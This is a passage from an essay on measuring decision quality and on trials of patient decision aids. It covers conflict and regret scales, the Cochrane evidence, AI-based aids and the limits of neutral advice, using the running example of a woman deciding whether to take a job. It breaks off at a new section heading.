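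According to the manual, people who score below 25 tend to go ahead with their decision, while those who score above 37.5 tend to delay or feel unsure about carrying it out. Ruth's score is well above the higher cut-off. Her subscores are more useful to an advisor than her total. They show that she feels fairly well informed but doesn't know what matters most to her, so another comparison of rents probably won't help.

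### Is less conflict better?

Many studies count a fall in decisional conflict as a success. Nelson, Han and colleagues (2007), in *Rethinking the objectives of decision aids*, argue that designers of decision aids should drop this goal because it is conceptually untenable. Feeling torn can be the right response to a hard choice, and someone who feels no conflict may have missed what is at stake. Elwyn, Frosch and Kobrin (2016), in *Implementing shared decision-making*, point out that people become more ambivalent when they realize they have options. A man who thought surgery was his only choice may be calm until he learns he could also have radiation. His conflict score would then rise because he understands his situation better.

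O'Connor's manual partly allows for this by attributing some conflict to the difficulty of the decision itself. It says that advisors can reduce only the part that comes from feeling uninformed, unclear about one's values, unsupported or pressured. But the total score includes the statement "This decision is easy for me to make", so Ruth could decide as well as anyone could and still get a worse score because the decision was hard. The manual also labels the two ends of the effective-decision subscale "good decision" and "bad decision", though the subscale's four statements cover only how she feels about her choice.

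The best argument for the total score is that it predicts what people do. The manual cites a study in which, with each additional unit of conflict, people were 59 times more likely to change their minds, 23 times more likely to delay and 5 times more likely to express regret. A unit is presumably one point on an older 1-to-5 scale, or 25 points out of 100. However, delaying or changing one's mind is sometimes wise.

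A more serious problem in comparing advisors is that a confident recommendation could lower conflict by replacing the person's own judgment. Suppose a friend firmly tells Ruth to take the job, and she is relieved. She now strongly agrees that she has enough advice, is clear about the best choice and feels sure. She agrees that the decision is easy, that she will stick with it and that she is satisfied. Her other answers stay the same. The sum falls from 32 to 19, and her total from 50 to 29.7, which is below the cut-off for delay and doubt. Yet she knows no more about the job and is no clearer about what matters to her. Her answer to the statement about pressure would reveal bullying, but it would not reveal that she had gladly let her friend decide.

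One reply is to use the subscales for feeling informed and being clear about values. In this example, those scores stay at 25 and 58.3 because the friend gave her no facts and no help with her values. *Measures of Decision Aid Quality* (Dowie et al.) quotes international standards that list both qualities among the core things to measure, and some trials report the informed subscale by itself. *Effectiveness of Technology-Based Interventions in Promoting Lung Cancer Screening Uptake and Decision-Making* (Elkefi, Gaillard and Wu, 2025) describes a lung cancer screening trial in which smokers who watched a video decision aid scored 27.1 on the informed subscale, against 42.1 for those who got standard education.

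This reply works against a bare recommendation, but both subscales still measure feelings, which can be wrong. Karschuck, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, tested 880 German patients just before and just after they used the tool. The patients felt much better informed afterwards, but their average score on five factual questions rose only from 2.3 to 3.0. The share who correctly identified whether surgery or radiation is more likely to cause leaking urine fell from 59% to 34%. A fluent advisor could probably produce the same false confidence, so researchers should test what people know as well as ask how informed they feel.

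The timing of the questionnaire matters too. In the same study, the average total fell from 37.5 to 20.1 immediately after people used the tool. An earlier randomized trial of the tool, with 1,115 patients, had found no effect on conflict one month later or at the final follow-up. Karschuck and colleagues think decisional conflict can be validly measured only while someone is still deciding, so the trial measured it too late. They may be right, but their own study had no comparison group, and 61% of users did not provide complete data. *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* found that most studies didn't report when in the decision process they had measured conflict, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

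### The Decision Regret Scale

In *Validation of a decision regret scale*, Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested a shorter questionnaire, which measures regret with five statements, on four groups of patients who had made different health decisions. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"). Agreement with the second and fourth statements indicates regret, so the scorer reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6. The scorer then subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25 and takes the average.

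Suppose Ruth took the job and answers a year later.

| Statement | Ruth's answer | After any reversal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| She regrets the choice (reversed) | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| She would make the same choice again | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| The choice did her a lot of harm (reversed) | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| The decision was wise | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Average | | | 175 ÷ 5 = 35 |

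The score is easy to miscalculate. The scoring note in PhenX Toolkit's *Data Collection Worksheet* omits the reversal and uses the sum instead of the average, which would give Ruth 225 on a scale that stops at 100.

Researchers often call a score above 25 strong regret, so Ruth's 35 would count. Others also include a score of exactly 25. The difference matters because scores from complete answers are always multiples of five, and the median was exactly 25 in *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey of 1,373 people.

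Regret also depends on how things turned out. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* covers 748 people who had made decisions about life support for a critically ill adult. Their median regret score six months later was 15, but scores were about 10 points higher when the patient had died or become severely dependent. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, on cancer patients' decisions about preserving fertility, explains that people can regret a choice because they blame themselves for deciding badly or because they learn that another option would have worked better. Only self-blame has much to do with how they decided, and it may be undeserved. Ruth's single score of 35 doesn't distinguish these two kinds of regret.

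Results also depend on when researchers ask about regret. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* followed people who were deciding for patients with prolonged loss of consciousness. The share with any regret fell from 52% one month after the patient lost consciousness to 46% at three months and 36% at six. But the share with high regret rose from 23% to 34% before falling to 18%, so a study that asked only at three months would have given an unusually bleak picture. Outside medicine, *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts* cites research in which people's short-term regrets were more often about things they had done, and their long-term regrets more often about things they hadn't. Ruth may therefore feel regret by Christmas if she moves, but not for ten years if she stays.

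### How common is regret?

Most people don't much regret their health decisions. A systematic review found 59 studies that used the regret scale for real health decisions. The mean score across the 44 that contributed averages was 16.5, well below the usual cut-off.

Regret scores vary widely between decisions. In *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost*, 108 men who received two kinds of radiation for prostate cancer averaged 11, and 12% scored above 25. In *Decision regret in patients with head-and-neck cancer undergoing radiotherapy*, the average was 23.6, and 39% scored above 25. In the Canadian pain survey, the average was 28.8, and half the respondents scored above 25. Those whose hardest decision was whether to stop a treatment averaged 41.2. Because the survey asked about each person's most difficult decision, it probably overstates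 how common regret is across all their decisions.

The systematic review found that regret was most often associated with higher decisional conflict, lower satisfaction with the decision, worse physical health afterwards and more anxiety. A separate review of 72 studies of cancer patients also linked it to an unsatisfactory decision-making process and lack of social support. A hard choice may cause both conflict beforehand and regret afterwards, and an anxious person may score high on both questionnaires whatever an advisor does. The association between conflict and regret therefore doesn't show that advisors can prevent regret by reducing conflict.

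Low regret doesn't always mean a decision was made well, either. A patient whose doctor never mentioned the alternative feels less regret because she can't easily imagine having chosen it.

### Did the choice fit the person's values?

Values-choice congruence seems closer to what a good decision should achieve. The best-known measure that includes it is Marteau, Michie and colleagues' measure of informed choice, which researchers mostly use for screening tests. As *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?* describes it, a woman makes an informed choice if she knows enough about screening and either has a positive attitude and takes the test, or has a negative attitude and declines it. Any other combination is classed as uninformed, even if she knows the facts but takes the test despite disliking it.

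It is hard to decide how much knowledge an informed choice requires. *Common methods of measuring ‘informed choice’ in screening participation* (Ghanouni, Renzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that tested knowledge with 13 questions. The study's researchers tried different pass marks between 8 and 13, and the share of people counted as having made an informed choice ranged from 19% to 88% depending on the pass mark. Giving every question equal marks is also debatable, because someone who thinks overdiagnosis is the main harm of screening would want a question about it to count for more.

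The combined result can also give very little information about values. *A Personalised and Gamified Digital Decision Aid for Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that at the start of a trial, 93% of participants had a positive attitude to screening but only 19% got at least 7 of 13 knowledge questions right. 17% met all the criteria for an informed choice, and most of the others failed because of the knowledge test. Ghanouni and colleagues compare informed choice to justice, which people rarely try to measure with a single yes-or-no result. They recommend reporting the parts separately, down to individual knowledge questions, which seems right.

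The method also measures attitudes toward the test, which are not quite the same as values. If Ruth has already decided to take the job, she will probably say she feels positive about it, so her choice will match her attitude almost automatically. Researchers can avoid this by asking about her goals. Sepucha (2013) describes questionnaires for common medical decisions. The short versions have five questions about knowledge, five about goals and four about the decision process.

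But then someone has to work out which option the goals favor. If Ruth rates money 8 out of 10, her partner's happiness 9 and recognition at work 7, it isn't obvious whether her ratings favor going or staying. A researcher could fit a statistical model to many people's goals and choices, then check whether Ruth chose as people with similar goals usually do. That makes other people's choices the standard, including any they made under pressure or by mistake. With conjoint analysis, the researcher would instead show Ruth pairs of imaginary jobs that differ in pay, distance and so on, and infer from her choices how much each feature matters to her. She might rate her partner's happiness highest and still keep picking the better-paid job. Hamilton and colleagues cite evidence that different methods elicit different preferences from patients. When two methods give different results for Ruth, there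 is no obvious way to tell which result reflects her real values, and she may not have had settled values before anyone asked.

### Measuring autonomy

Researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people about their experience. To measure perceived control, they ask who made the decision and how much say the person had. For autonomy support, they ask about the advisor, for example whether a doctor offered choices, listened and tried to understand the patient's view before suggesting anything. For the sense of agency, they ask how far people feel that their actions are their own.

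All of these measures concern autonomy as control, and they mostly capture whether people feel in control. If an advisor tells Ruth the salary, hides the rent and listens warmly, she may report full control and excellent support. Elwyn and colleagues note that patients in trials of decision aids reported being more involved in their decisions. But they also note that only one of the randomized trials of decision support between 1990 and 2006 tried to study what happened in the conversation. Independent observers can rate recordings of appointments, although Hamilton and colleagues warn that observers have biases too.

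Low perceived control isn't always a failure of autonomy. Among the German prostate patients, 62% wanted to decide with their doctor, 34% wanted an active role and 4% a passive one. Elwyn and colleagues distinguish "mandatory autonomy", which requires patients to take part in every decision, from "optional autonomy", which lets them choose how much to take part. Most supporters of shared decision-making prefer optional autonomy. On that view, researchers should compare the role a person had with the role she wanted, instead of giving the best score to whoever decided most independently.

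Autonomy as self-understanding is harder to measure. The values clarity subscale measures whether Ruth feels clear about her values, and congruence measures compare her choice with the values she reports. If she sincerely believes she wants money when she really wants recognition, she could score well on both. Asking her again after a few months in the job might reveal the mistake, but by then her values may have changed.

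None of these measures shows whether Ruth has examined her values critically, which is what the Emanuels meant by autonomy when they argued for the deliberative doctor. A researcher could ask Ruth for the best objection to the value she ranked first, then see whether her ranking survives it. The result would be hard to interpret, since she may change her ranking because she has thought well or because someone has worn her down. An advisor who gives Ruth good reasons to doubt her priorities could easily raise her conflict score, and so look worse in a trial than the friend who just told her to take the job.

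## What have randomized trials of patient decision aids found?

Researchers have tested patient decision aids in more than 200 randomized trials, often with these measures. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website about one choice. It states the decision, sets out the benefits and harms of each option, and helps the patient work out which matter most to her. It supplements a consultation.

*Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* (Jansen, Henskens and colleagues, 2025) tested a Dutch website for women who are about to have a mastectomy and must decide whether, when and how to have the breast reconstructed. The website takes 15 to 20 minutes to use. The woman compares the types of surgery, with photographs and the risks of each, and answers short questions that check her understanding. She then marks on a scale how much different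 things matter to her. At the end she gets a summary of her preferences and open questions to take to the surgeon.

Patient decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another, according to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration has worked on quality standards for these aids since 2003. In *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) present the latest version, on which 202 people from 26 countries voted. It has seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, ten that it needs to meet to limit bias, and 54 that are desirable.

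Balance is one of the ten. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, explain it as a neutral, complete and non-directive account of each option's good and bad features. The original IPDAS checklist had a more concrete criterion, equal detail in fonts, order and the display of statistics. Several useful checks are desirable rather than essential, such as giving both survival and death rates and showing that undecided patients found the aid balanced. The latest version also moved reporting the uncertainty around the probabilities from essential to desirable, which seems a mistake for choices that depend on small or disputed benefits.

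The standards are also lenient about values. To qualify, an aid must either ask patients which features matter most to them or describe what it is like to live with the outcomes. An interactive exercise is desirable but not required. So every decision aid takes the informative role, and most add part of the interpretive one. Many leave out the interpretive doctor's last step of saying which option seems to fit the patient's values.

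### The Cochrane review

The main summary of the evidence is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical research. It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, most often about heart treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment. The comparison groups received "usual care", which could be general information, a risk assessment, a summary of guidelines, material on an unrelated topic or nothing.

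| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid (95% interval) | Trials (participants) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 (25,492) | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 (12,104) | High |
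| Feeling unclear about values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 (11,880) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 (4,348) | High |
| Decision regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 (3,707) | High |

The interval is the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for regret includes zero, so the reviewers found no difference.

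The result for knowledge is the most solid, because patients' feelings about the aid have little effect on a test score. Cochrane calls the gain large, though it amounts to about one more right answer on a ten-question test. Aids also improve patients' estimates of the risks. If 30 in 100 patients would get the odds about right without an aid, 58 would with one.

Decision aids make patients feel less uninformed and less unclear about their values, but these effects are smaller than they may look. The average effect on each three-statement subscale is about the same as moving one answer by one step, which changes the score by 8.3 points. Many patients must have known that they had received something extra, and may have reported feeling better informed partly for that reason. In 161 of the 209 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had been kept unaware of who got the aid.

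Decision aids also made patients less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. In a group of 100 patients where 25 would do so without an aid, 18 would do so with one. The reviewers count this as a benefit, but if patients should be free to choose how much they take part, it benefits only those who wanted a bigger say.

Congruence matters most for a value-laden choice. If 40 in 100 people without an aid would make an informed choice that fits their values, 70 would with one. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, Cochrane's summary for the public, explains that the certainty of this estimate is only moderate because so few of the trials contributed results. The measure also tests knowledge, so an aid could raise the figure by teaching people facts without helping them apply their values.

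Decision aids added little time to consultations. Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer (0.8 to 2.2 minutes) when doctor and patient used the aid together, but not when the patient had used it beforehand.

Aids can also change what people choose. In the review's 2014 version, people with an aid were 21% less likely to choose major elective surgery and 13% less likely to choose a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. Yet *Values Clarification Methods in Decision Support Tools for Lung Cancer Screening* reports that such tools about doubled the odds that people got screened. These changes could mean that patients had been expecting too much from surgery and had never heard of lung screening, or that some of the tools favored one option.

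### Why regret hardly changed

Cochrane's reviewers treated regret as a possible harm, presumably because a patient who has taken part in a decision may blame herself if it goes badly. The evidence is reassuring about that harm but disappointing as evidence of benefit, since it is consistent with an average fall in regret of at most about three points.

Regret was already low, averaging 16.5 out of 100 in the earlier review of health decisions, and an aid can't change the part that depends on how the treatment turned out. An aid may also have two effects on regret that partly cancel out, because better-informed patients are more likely to choose what suits them but also know exactly what they turned down.

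The researchers may also have asked too early. Feldman-Stewart, Tong and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Explicit Values Clarification Exercises in a Patient Decision Aid*, gave 156 patients with early prostate cancer the same computerized information, and 81 of them also did exercises to clarify their values. That day, the two groups did equally well, and decisional conflict fell in both. Their regret did not differ significantly three months after treatment, but after more than a year, the patients who had done the exercises had less regret.

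The late difference could be chance, because this is one small trial with several outcomes and several follow-ups. If it is real, a possible reason is that at three months a man may still hope a side effect will pass, and only later learn whether he can live with it.

### Do the values exercises help?

Both groups in the prostate trial had the same information, so the trial tested the values exercises separately from the rest of the aid. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) collected randomized trials of 43 such exercises, from lists of pros and cons to structured conversations. The exercises led to about 4 fewer choices in every 100 (2 to 6 fewer) that went against the person's stated values, compared with no exercise or just a suggestion to think about what matters. They also reduced decisional conflict by a fifth of a standard deviation, or roughly 3 or 4 points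 on the 100-point scale.

These effects are small and well below what one might expect from Cochrane's 1.75. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is consistent with most of the benefit of decision aids coming from the facts. Of the 43 methods, 18 were tested on people who were only imagining the decision.

Some individual results are more encouraging. Witteman and colleagues include a trial by Kennedy and colleagues of 894 women with heavy periods. Information alone didn't affect which treatment the women had. When they also talked through their preferences with someone, fewer had the more invasive treatment, they were more satisfied, and their care cost less. Their clinicians more often thought the appointment had run long.

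Talking about values can also be upsetting. Among 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, discussing what they wanted from their care improved communication with their doctors but increased their distress, and it didn't reduce decisional conflict. The exercises reduced regret in a trial with 743 prostate cancer patients, but not in one with 374 women with abnormal bleeding or one with 710 pregnant women choosing prenatal tests.

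Multicriteria decision analysis, in which a program combines the person's ratings and shows which option fits them, did best on congruence. Suppose Ruth rates money 8, her partner's happiness 9 and recognition 7. The program also needs a score for how well each option does on each of these. If accepting the job scores 9, 2 and 6, its total is 8 × 9 + 9 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 132. If declining scores 4, 9 and 5, its total is 8 × 4 + 9 × 9 + 7 × 5 = 148, so declining fits better. But if the new job would bring her more recognition than she assumed, 9 instead of 6, accepting fits better, by 153 to 148.

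This is the closest a decision aid comes to the interpretive doctor, since it shows the patient which option seems to suit her. But its good results on congruence may be partly circular. If Ruth chooses the option the program shows, her choice will match her ratings even if she thought about them for only a few seconds.

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) studied conjoint analysis as a values exercise in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*. The exercise was associated with better congruence between people's values and their choices, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. Either the exercise helps in a way people don't notice, or it is easier to match a choice to some ratings than to help people understand what they want.

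### Why some recent studies found no effect

In Jansen and colleagues' trial, 134 Dutch women had usual care for breast reconstruction, and half also used the website. The website made no significant difference to their decisional conflict, their part in the decision or the surgery they chose. A year after surgery, average regret was 16 in both groups.

Usual care at this hospital was very good. Women got leaflets, an explanation with photographs and drawings, a link to another website and extra appointments if they wanted them. The first consultation with the plastic surgeon lasted about 43 minutes even without the aid. The researchers had planned the trial expecting a conflict score of 34 in the comparison group, but it was 20. An earlier trial by Sherman and colleagues had found a clear benefit from a breast reconstruction aid when the comparison group got whatever information their hospitals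 normally gave.

Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, studied people in Singapore aged 70 or over with kidney failure, who could start dialysis or have only their symptoms treated. The study compared 52 patients who had ordinary counseling with a later group of 23 whose counselors also used a decision aid, so it was not a randomized trial. Sessions in both groups were scheduled for 45 minutes, and conflict fell to about 10 in both.

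The aid may have helped these patients in a way the conflict scores didn't measure. After ordinary counseling, 31% still didn't know that they could manage without dialysis, compared with 17% in the aid group. Patients in the aid group were also less likely to start dialysis within six months, although with 23 people that result is fragile.

The trials with positive results had much weaker comparisons. In *Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) randomized 98 patients in Xi'an, China, who had just learned that they had a small growth in the lung. Most such growths are harmless, and the patients could wait and have more scans, get a biopsy or have surgery. A doctor recommended at least two plans to each patient. In one group, a nurse then spent about 20 minutes with each patient, going through a paper decision aid and asking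 what mattered to them. In the other group, nurses only explained the practical arrangements for the plan the patient had picked.

The effect was very large, but no one can tell how much of it came from the aid, because twenty minutes with a trained and attentive nurse would probably reassure many people who have just heard that they might have cancer, even without the aid.

| Study | What the comparison group had | Conflict without the aid | Reduction with the aid |
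|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdemir and colleagues | 45-minute counseling session | 10 | None |
| Jansen and colleagues | Leaflets, pictures and a long consultation | 20 | 3 (not significant) |
| Sherman and colleagues | Whatever each hospital normally gave | 36 | 8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Doctor's advice and practical instructions | 48 | 25 |

The aid added less when the comparison group was doing better. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a comparison group that does worse by chance also makes the aid look better. Four studies are also too few to prove much, and the Dutch trial was so small that its results can't quite rule out an effect as big as Sherman's. Still, an aid probably does most for patients whom nobody else has helped, which is the simplest explanation of the pattern.

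The fourth recent study, Auyeung, Mak and colleagues' *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid* (2025), randomized 148 people in Hong Kong with symptoms of depression. One group spent 15 minutes on a website that compared face-to-face therapy with guided online therapy. The comparison group had no professional help and spent 15 minutes searching the web in their own way. Conflict fell more with the aid, mainly because people felt better informed, better supported and more able to decide well. They did not become significantly clearer about their values, even though the website had them rate the importance of factors such as cost and waiting time and gave them a personal report. They were also no more satisfied with their decision.

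The aid also raised the odds that a person preferred internet therapy to 2.3 times the odds after a web search. The researchers had expected the aid to improve people's opinion of internet therapy, and they suggest that such aids could increase its use. Greater use may be good for people who would otherwise wait months for treatment, but it is an odd aim for a tool that is meant to be neutral.

### Aids built with AI

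AI was first used in decision aids to make predictions. Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, randomized 129 people with knee arthritis who were considering a knee replacement. One group used an aid that gave personalized estimates based on their own reports of pain and function, while the other received only educational material. People who used the aid scored higher on the trial's measure of decision quality, were more involved in the decision and more satisfied, and later had better knee function.

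*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (2025) reports a second randomized trial of this kind of tool. One group received the full aid, which combined education, an assessment of the patient's preferences and personalized predictions, while the comparison group again received only education. In trials designed this way, any benefit is hard to credit to the AI because it could come from the preference questions, which a paper leaflet could include just as well. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would have to give both groups the same questions and only one group the predictions.

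*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that recommends treatments for arthritis that began in childhood. It bases its recommendations on the patient's history and answers to a questionnaire about preferences. It runs on o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. Because the tool gives advice, it isn't really a decision aid by the IPDAS definition.

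Three specialists rated the tool's output on ten real cases. They judged it acceptable for safety in 97% of their ratings, and for taking account of the patient's preferences in the same share. They judged the choice of treatment acceptable in only 70% and factual consistency in 60%. In three cases, for example, the tool recommended a drug alone to patients whose disease had previously been controlled only when they took that drug with others.

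The tool agreed with each specialist on the treatment in one case out of ten, and the specialists agreed with each other in one case or none. Because the specialists agreed so rarely, these figures don't show how good the tool's recommendations were.

The 34 patients who gave their opinion liked the tool more for its questionnaire and plain explanations than for its recommendations. They thought the questionnaire would make them reflect before an appointment and the explanations would give them the confidence to speak up. When asked whether the tool would help them choose a medicine, 52% answered "maybe". One patient worried that others would trust it too much and then clash with their doctors.

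*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (2026) reports a small randomized pilot of a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer. Average decisional conflict was 33 with the chatbot and 53 in the comparison group, and regret was 17.5 against 37. The two groups ended with almost the same score on a knowledge test, 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10. If the differences in conflict and regret are real, the chatbot made people more comfortable with their decision without teaching them noticeably more. The pilot was too small to settle whether they are, and because it was a feasibility study, it can't show whether patients decide any better. A full trial is due to follow.

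### Neutral information against a recommendation

These trials are limited evidence about which role an advisor should take, because they nearly always compare a decision aid with usual care and hardly ever with a recommendation. Usual care may well include a recommendation, since many doctors say what they would do, but a trial can't measure the effect of that advice unless it controls what doctors say. In the Xi'an trial, patients in both groups had heard the doctor's recommendations before the nurse came in, so the trial tested neutral help added to advice and can't show how patients would have done with neutral help alone.

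Trials of decision analysis come closest to the missing comparison, because a decision analysis program ends by showing which option fits best. Witteman and colleagues describe one trial with 742 pregnant women who had previously had a cesarean. The program reduced their decisional conflict, and more of them gave birth vaginally. In another study, 90 men imagined they had prostate cancer and tried different versions of an aid. They preferred the version that calculated a result from their ratings to one that only asked for the ratings and to one without any exercise. So at least some people like to be told which option fits their own values.

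A calculated result is still quite different from a doctor's recommendation, because it uses only the weights the patient has entered and isn't backed by the doctor's experience or authority. A patient may find it easier to ignore a total of 148 than a surgeon who says "I'd have the operation".

We also don't know how far these results apply outside medicine. Developers of medical aids can often use studies of what happened to thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has comparable figures on people who moved to Ruth's new city for work. An aid could still help her list her options and notice that she has been ignoring what the move would mean for her partner. Researchers could test whether that would serve her better than a well-informed friend who listened for an hour and then said "turn it down." They would have to give everyone the same facts, add a recommendation for a random half,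 and then check what people knew, whether their choices fit their values, and how they felt a year or two later.

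## Can an advisor lay out the options neutrally?

Decision aids and informative doctors both depend on an advisor's ability to set out the options without favoring any. The best reason to want this is that the person choosing has to live with the result. Only Ruth can say what the extra money is worth to her, and an advisor who gives her only the facts leaves that judgment to her.

Neutrality would also protect her from the advisor's bias, which she usually can't see. A surgeon may sincerely believe in operating, and a friend who regrets never leaving home may think everyone should leave. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor pressed for a different operation from the one the Emanuels' doctor wanted, and a patient who met only one of them couldn't have known how much of the advice came from the evidence. Bias matters more in an AI system, because a slight bias that does little harm in one friend could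 push many users the same way.

These are reasons to want a neutral advisor, but they don't show that anyone can be one.

### The same odds in different words

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. They had to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people survive each treatment, and others read how many die. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, reproduce the figures, which are for every 100 patients:

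| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 die, 90 survive | 0 die, 100 survive |
| By one year | 32 have died, 68 are alive | 23 have died, 77 are alive |
| By five years | 66 have died, 34 are alive | 78 have died, 22 are alive |

Surgery kills some patients at once, but more patients are alive after five years. Of the people who read about survival, 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% of those who read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues thought the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels bigger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. The wording affected physicians as well as patients.

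More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments instead of leaving them unlabeled, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the odds at each point in time. An advisor can deal with the effect of quoting survival or death rates by giving both. The other two effects are harder to handle neutrally, because a patient has to know which treatment is the surgery, and life expectancy is as accurate as the odds.

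Macchi and Zulato have a more hopeful explanation of the survival and death result. They gave the original wording to 150 students in Milan and found a much bigger effect, with 81.3% preferring surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the death version. The effect also appeared among students of medicine and statistics. But many who read the death version thought the numbers were wrong. The death figures are running totals, so the 32 patients who have died by one year include the 10 who died during treatment. Some students added the figures together and got 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients. The survival figures are harder to misread this way, because anyone alive at five years must have been alive at one year.

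In a second study, with 180 students, half read a clearer version in which 10 patients die during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years, which adds up to 66. Among them the effect vanished, and 73.3% of those who read about survival chose surgery, as did 71.1% of those who read about deaths. A third study, with 430 people, used only the death figures. With running totals, 17.0% chose surgery and about half thought the numbers were wrong. With the clearer wording, 68.5% chose surgery and 11.4% thought the numbers were wrong.

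So at least part of this effect seems to come from misunderstanding, which an advisor can fix by writing more clearly. Macchi and Zulato accept that other explanations are possible, and their result doesn't apply to the effects of naming the treatments or giving life expectancy. Their result also shows that a list can mislead people badly even when every number on it is correct.

### Preferences that people make up as they go

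Clear wording lets an advisor present options neutrally only if people already know what they want. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argue in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* that preferences are often "ill-formed", so wording and starting points inevitably influence what people choose. On this view, people partly construct their preferences as they choose.

If Ruth has already decided how much each thing matters to her, confusing advice can at worst lead her into a mistake, and clearing up the confusion will correct it. But if she is deciding how much each thing matters as she reads, she does so partly from the advisor's list, and she has no earlier preference to go back to.

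Clean examples of constructed preferences are hard to find. Thaler and Sunstein describe a study of employees who had chosen their own retirement investments. The researchers showed each employee the likely retirement income from three unlabeled portfolios, including the employee's own. Only 20% preferred their own to the one that matched their coworkers' median choices. Perhaps they had never had firm preferences about risk, or they may not have understood what they were buying. The lung cancer experiment has the same weakness, since many of the people who read about deaths seem to have misread the figures.

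The view is most plausible about trade-offs. Ruth has probably never had to decide how much money would make up for a year of seeing her partner only at weekends, so an advisor who mentions the salary first could well affect her answer. Her affection for him, though, existed before she read any list of options.

### The cafeteria argument

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), the economist Thaler and the legal scholar Sunstein argue that some steering is unavoidable. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She could arrange it to make her customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. They doubt that anyone would recommend the last two. They call the first option "libertarian paternalism" because it aims to make customers better off but still lets them take whatever they like. This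 approach later became better known as nudging.

The paper's real-world example is retirement saving. An employer needs a rule for workers who never return the enrollment form. When one company enrolled new workers automatically and let them opt out, initial enrollment rose from 49% to 86%. The paper argues that requiring everyone to choose doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises enrollment and many workers would rather not have to choose.

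The argument shows that influence is often unavoidable, but that doesn't justify steering. Thaler and Sunstein define a paternalistic policy as one that somebody selects with the goal of influencing people's choices for their own good. A few pages later, they describe the paternalism they call unavoidable only as "effects on individual choices", leaving out the goal. By their own definition, a director who shuffles the dishes every morning affects what people eat without being paternalistic. An advisor can likewise list Ruth's options in random order, which may still affect her choice but isn't intended to steer it.

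An advisor who knows that the order of the options matters is, up to a point, responsible for its effects, even if they are unintended. A doctor who knows that running totals of deaths confuse people shouldn't use them, however innocent the motive. But the doctor can prevent that confusion without promoting either treatment.

Steering is also much easier to defend in a cafeteria than in Ruth's case. Most people agree that schoolchildren would do well to eat more apples and fewer Twinkies, and most workers eventually join the savings plan anyway. Thaler and Sunstein count a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited ability to think and no lack of willpower. Ruth could have all of these and still not know how much her partner's friendships should count. When planners can't tell what is best, they suggest copying what the majority would choose, picking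 the rule that the fewest people opt out of, or requiring people to decide for themselves. The majority's choice is little help to Ruth, whose circumstances and values may be quite different, and the neutral advisor already wanted to leave the decision to her.

### The profession that tried

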